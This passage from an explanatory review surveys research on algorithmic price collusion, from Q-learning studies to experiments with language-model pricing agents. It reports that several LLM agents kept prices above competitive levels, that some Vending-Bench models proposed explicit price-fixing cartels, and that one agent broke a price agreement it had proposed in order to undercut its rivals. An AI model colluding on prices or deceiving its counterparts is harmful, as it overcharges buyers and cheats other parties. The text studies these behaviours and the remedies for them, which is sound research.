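Real markets also change while the programs learn. Den Boer and colleagues want any future demonstration of algorithmic collusion to include random demand, which neither Klein's baseline nor Calvano's has. A thesis at the Universidad de San Andrés, *Collusion and artificial intelligence*, adds randomly changing costs to sequential pricing by Q-learners. The programs still settled on a shared price or an Edgeworth cycle when the uncertainty was moderate, but with more uncertainty only price wars remained. Profits stayed above the competitive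 level, so Klein's result doesn't depend on perfectly stable costs, but the uncertainty made collusion harder to reach.

### High prices without threats

Buyers pay a high price whether collusion or failed learning causes it. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) quotes Abada and co-authors, who define algorithmic collusion as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. This definition covers both causes. Calvano and colleagues cared about the cause partly because they expected firms to abandon programs that fail to optimise. Recent theory shows that high prices can last even when neither seller is making a mistake or threatening the other.

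Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, study two sellers with no costs whose buyers will pay up to 1. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best fixed price would have earned. The second draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, whatever its rival does, so it can't make threats. They prove that both sellers earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue, and that prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price. The price factor in the proof is small, but their numerical evidence suggests it is at least 0.74.

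A simple example reaches that figure. Suppose the second seller charges 1 with probability 0.37 and otherwise spreads its prices between 0.37 and 1, so that for any price p in that range, it charges more than p with probability 0.37/p. The first seller then earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 on average at any such p. It therefore loses nothing by charging just under 1, and a slight adjustment to the second seller's prices makes that its best choice. The second seller then undercuts it 63% of the time and also earns 0.37 on average. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, in a market where competition would push the price close to zero.

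If the first seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, a stricter kind of no-regret algorithm, the second can draw its prices from a distribution that leaves neither seller able to gain by switching to any other algorithm. The pair is then an equilibrium in the choice of algorithm, whereas Q-learning did badly against Exp3. The proof shows that high prices without punishment need not come from bad optimisation. But it concerns different programs from Klein's, so it doesn't answer the objections about his learning time or his matched sellers.

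Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (October 2025), the computer scientist Jason Hartline argues that it isn't, because collusion requires two parties. He would allow only no-swap-regret pricing algorithms, which lead to competitive prices when both sellers use them. Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, told the magazine that he had no answer for regulators. Klein's proposed audit wouldn't help regulators here, because the second seller's program doesn't react to a rival's price cut.

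## What it does and does not show about language-model pricing agents

Klein's programs began each run with a table of zeros and needed hundreds of thousands of periods to fill it with useful numbers. A large language model starts with what it learned about markets, competitors and price wars from its training text. In a typical pricing experiment, the model receives a message each period containing written instructions and recent market data, and it replies with a price. Its weights usually stay fixed during the run, so it can use what it learned in earlier periods only if the next message includes that information, as a table of past prices or as notes the model wrote.

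Klein's explanation of how collusion develops doesn't carry over to language models. A language model can choose a plausible price within a few periods, without a long phase of random pricing, so the objection that learning takes too long largely no longer applies. His research question, his comparison with competitive and monopoly prices, and his tests for punishment are still relevant.

### High prices within 300 periods

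In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. Two sellers set prices simultaneously. Their products differ slightly, so the seller with the higher price loses some customers but not all. Each unit costs 1, the competitive price is 1.47, and the price that maximises joint profit is 1.92. Each model receives both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its own notes. It isn't told the demand formula or that its rival is a computer program, and the two cannot exchange messages.

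In December 2023 and January 2024, Fish and colleagues ran GPT-4 21 times under each of two instructions, with 300 periods per run. Both instructions make long-run profit the top priority. The first also tells the model not to take actions that undermine profitability. The second encourages risky or aggressive experiments and includes the information that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices in the last 50 periods averaged 1.69 under the second instruction, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Prices were higher under the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and joint profits came close to the maximum. The extra information in the second instruction doesn't explain the gap, because models given the first instruction also answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more.

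Prices stayed high under small random shocks to demand, which den Boer and colleagues had wanted future experiments to include. They also stayed high when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using only the first instruction. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, so GPT-5.2 still overcharged buyers but gained less from it than GPT-4 had.

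The second instruction doesn't raise prices with every model. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the first instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second instruction, the average price fell below the competitive level.

### Fear of price wars

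Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the plans that GPT-4 wrote to itself. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Of those 221, 60% came from runs with the first instruction, which produced the higher prices.

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with its choices, so Fish and colleagues also tested whether the text affected prices. They went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced the model's plan with a sentence warning against price wars, deleted its other notes and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences favouring undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so deleting the notes can't explain the rise. The effects are small, but each comes from changing the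 notes for a single period.

The evidence that rivals would retaliate is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how sellers reacted to each other from period 101 onwards. With the first instruction, a seller lowered its price by about 0.01 in the period after its rival cut by 0.10. Prices were also sticky, so if the rival's cut were permanent, the seller's response would eventually grow to about 0.02.

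That response is too small to deter undercutting. At the monopoly price, each seller earns 33.75 per period. A seller that permanently cut its price by 0.10 would earn about 37, even after its rival's full response. In Klein's equilibrium runs, the rival's reaction made undercutting unprofitable. GPT-4 seems instead to have passed up profitable price cuts, which looks more like a failure to optimise than like Klein's collusive equilibria. However, the estimate covers only price changes that the models made on their own. A larger cut might provoke a stronger response, and Klein's forced-deviation test is designed to check whether it does.

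### Sellers with different models

Fish and colleagues mostly gave both sellers the same model and the same instruction. When they gave the two sellers different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, and the seller whose instruction mentioned undercutting earned more.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers more widely, mainly using DeepSeek-R1. They controlled each seller's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. In the January 2026 revision, two patient sellers priced 22% above the competitive level, while two short-sighted ones priced competitively, as Klein's short-sighted programs did. The rise was only 10% when a patient seller faced a short-sighted one, and 7% when both were patient but one had less access to its rival's past prices. Vaguer wording about patience may not lower prices.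 In spring 2025, Fish and colleagues added to their second instruction that earlier profit is preferable to later profit, and the average price stayed at 1.69.

A difference in model size hardly mattered. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 21% together, with the larger leading and the smaller following.

Adding sellers had an uneven effect. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The increase with three may partly reflect how much sellers could gain by colluding. In the market used by Fish and colleagues, a perfect cartel would raise the price 31% above the competitive level with two sellers and 54% with four.

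Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learner. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner's table was frozen and 8% above it when the Q-learner kept adapting. They conclude that mixing the two methods prevents sustained collusion. But their runs lasted only 1,000 periods, far fewer than Klein's.

Competing firms may also buy their software from different AI companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in September 2026 with four sellers and four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Profit figures are shares of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make, so a negative figure means that sellers earned less than they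 would under competition.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of cartel's extra profit | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
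| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The all-GPT markets earned low profits because prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because GPT competed. Mixing models didn't reliably lower profits. The mixed markets averaged 31% of the cartel's extra profit and the single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model was much more competitive than the single-model average, and it was the only mix whose difference remained statistically significant, on one of Lee's tests, after correction for the number of comparisons. Since a model's results against copies of itself don't predict its results in a mixed market, Lee's experiment supports the call by Hammond and colleagues to test agents together.

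Much of the pattern seems to come from the models' opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before either had seen any market data. Their prices then usually fell and almost stopped moving after about 30 periods. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and earned more, and the Gemini sellers mostly let them. Klein's price cycles had a similar imbalance, with one seller bearing the cost of keeping prices up.

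Regular punishment can't have held these prices up. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at the sellers' opening price of 3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The outcome was bad for sellers as well as buyers, so the word "cooperative" in a model's notes is poor evidence of successful collusion.

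### Limiting what the models see

Klein suggested that regulators could restrict the information that pricing programs receive. Language models respond to such restrictions, but less predictably than his programs would. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues had used. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level. So did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary, and doing both lowered prices further. Each version had only five runs, and their results varied widely.

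Bichler and colleagues also used a market closer to Klein's, in which the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. When the models set a price every period and received the full history, including the rival's prices, buyers kept only 15% of the gains from trade. Buyers kept 95% when sellers used the same model but received only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods. An audit of the underlying model alone would miss this difference.

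Hiding a rival's price from one seller may not prevent high prices if the rival keeps its own price high. In a single 300-period run, a seller that couldn't see its rival's price found from its own sales that high prices still brought in customers. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, with a cost of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.36.

The same experiments are also relevant to why a firm would choose such software, a question den Boer and colleagues raised about Q-learning. The version that saw only summaries earned 71–72% of total profit against each of four standard learning algorithms over 2,000 periods, mainly by undercutting them. A firm could therefore have a commercial reason to adopt a language model even without collusion. But an algorithm called coin betting, which can calculate what every other price would have earned, earned 71% of total profit against the full-history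 version over 300 periods.

Garra tried three other remedies with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the first instruction. The average price was 1.73 without any remedy and fell to 1.58 when the instructions warned that the market was monitored. It fell to 1.51 when the simulation deducted a penalty for persistent overcharging from the sellers' profits, and to 1.33, below the competitive level for that market, when Garra added a third seller that priced at random. Each condition had seven runs, and Garra calls the effects exploratory. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, as Lee describes it, outside enforcement also reduced collusion between language models, but a ban written into their instructions did not.

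### Agreements in words

The models in these experiments could signal to each other only through prices. An agent that runs a business may also have email and can then propose a cartel outright, which Klein's programs could not do. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a language model manages a vending machine for a year and tries to make money. In the Arena version, several models compete at the same location.

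In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to a rival there that both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the business magazine Inc. Futurism reported that the model had formed a price-fixing cartel. This is explicit collusion, the kind Kühn and Tadelis thought sellers would realistically need. It also leaves messages an investigator can read, so it is easier to detect than the silent coordination Klein studied.

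Later models differed. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 declined to raise prices together with a rival because this was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs attributed such refusals to fear of bad consequences, whereas earlier models had more often given ethical reasons. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026), Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to initiate price collusion. In other in-house business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

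An agreement doesn't guarantee high prices. Andon Labs' next test put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in competition. They could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch in July, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum drink price of $2.15 when all three were paying $1.50 a bottle. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

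Fish and colleagues cite Andon Labs' February result as a reason to think collusion in real markets could be worse than in their own experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour shows that communication can also help one seller exploit the others. The Vending-Bench results are better evidence of what models will attempt than of how much buyers would lose, and models may not attempt the same things in real businesses. Andon Labs notes that a model can rationalise misconduct if it doesn't think its actions affect real people.

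### Use in real markets

Some firms already let generative AI influence prices. Keppo and colleagues report that Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop in an experiment called Project Vend, and that Delta Air Lines announced it was using generative AI to set a portion of its domestic fares. Fish and colleagues name Virgin Atlantic as another airline that has adopted such tools. Generative AI includes more than language models, so the airlines' systems may work quite differently from the agents in these experiments.

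Other known uses are small or keep a person involved. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real vending machines run by language-model agents, which had total sales of just over $14,000. Bichler and colleagues describe commercial templates for shop-management agents that can prepare price changes for a human operator to approve. None of the experiments above included a manager who could reject a price.

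There is still no evidence on how language models affect real prices. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the use of language models in pricing was too recent to have produced public data at scale. Adams and co-authors, cited by Fish and colleagues, found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing, but they studied AI pricing in general, not language models specifically. The field studies that Lee reviewed in October 2026, including those of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers, all concern older kinds of pricing software.
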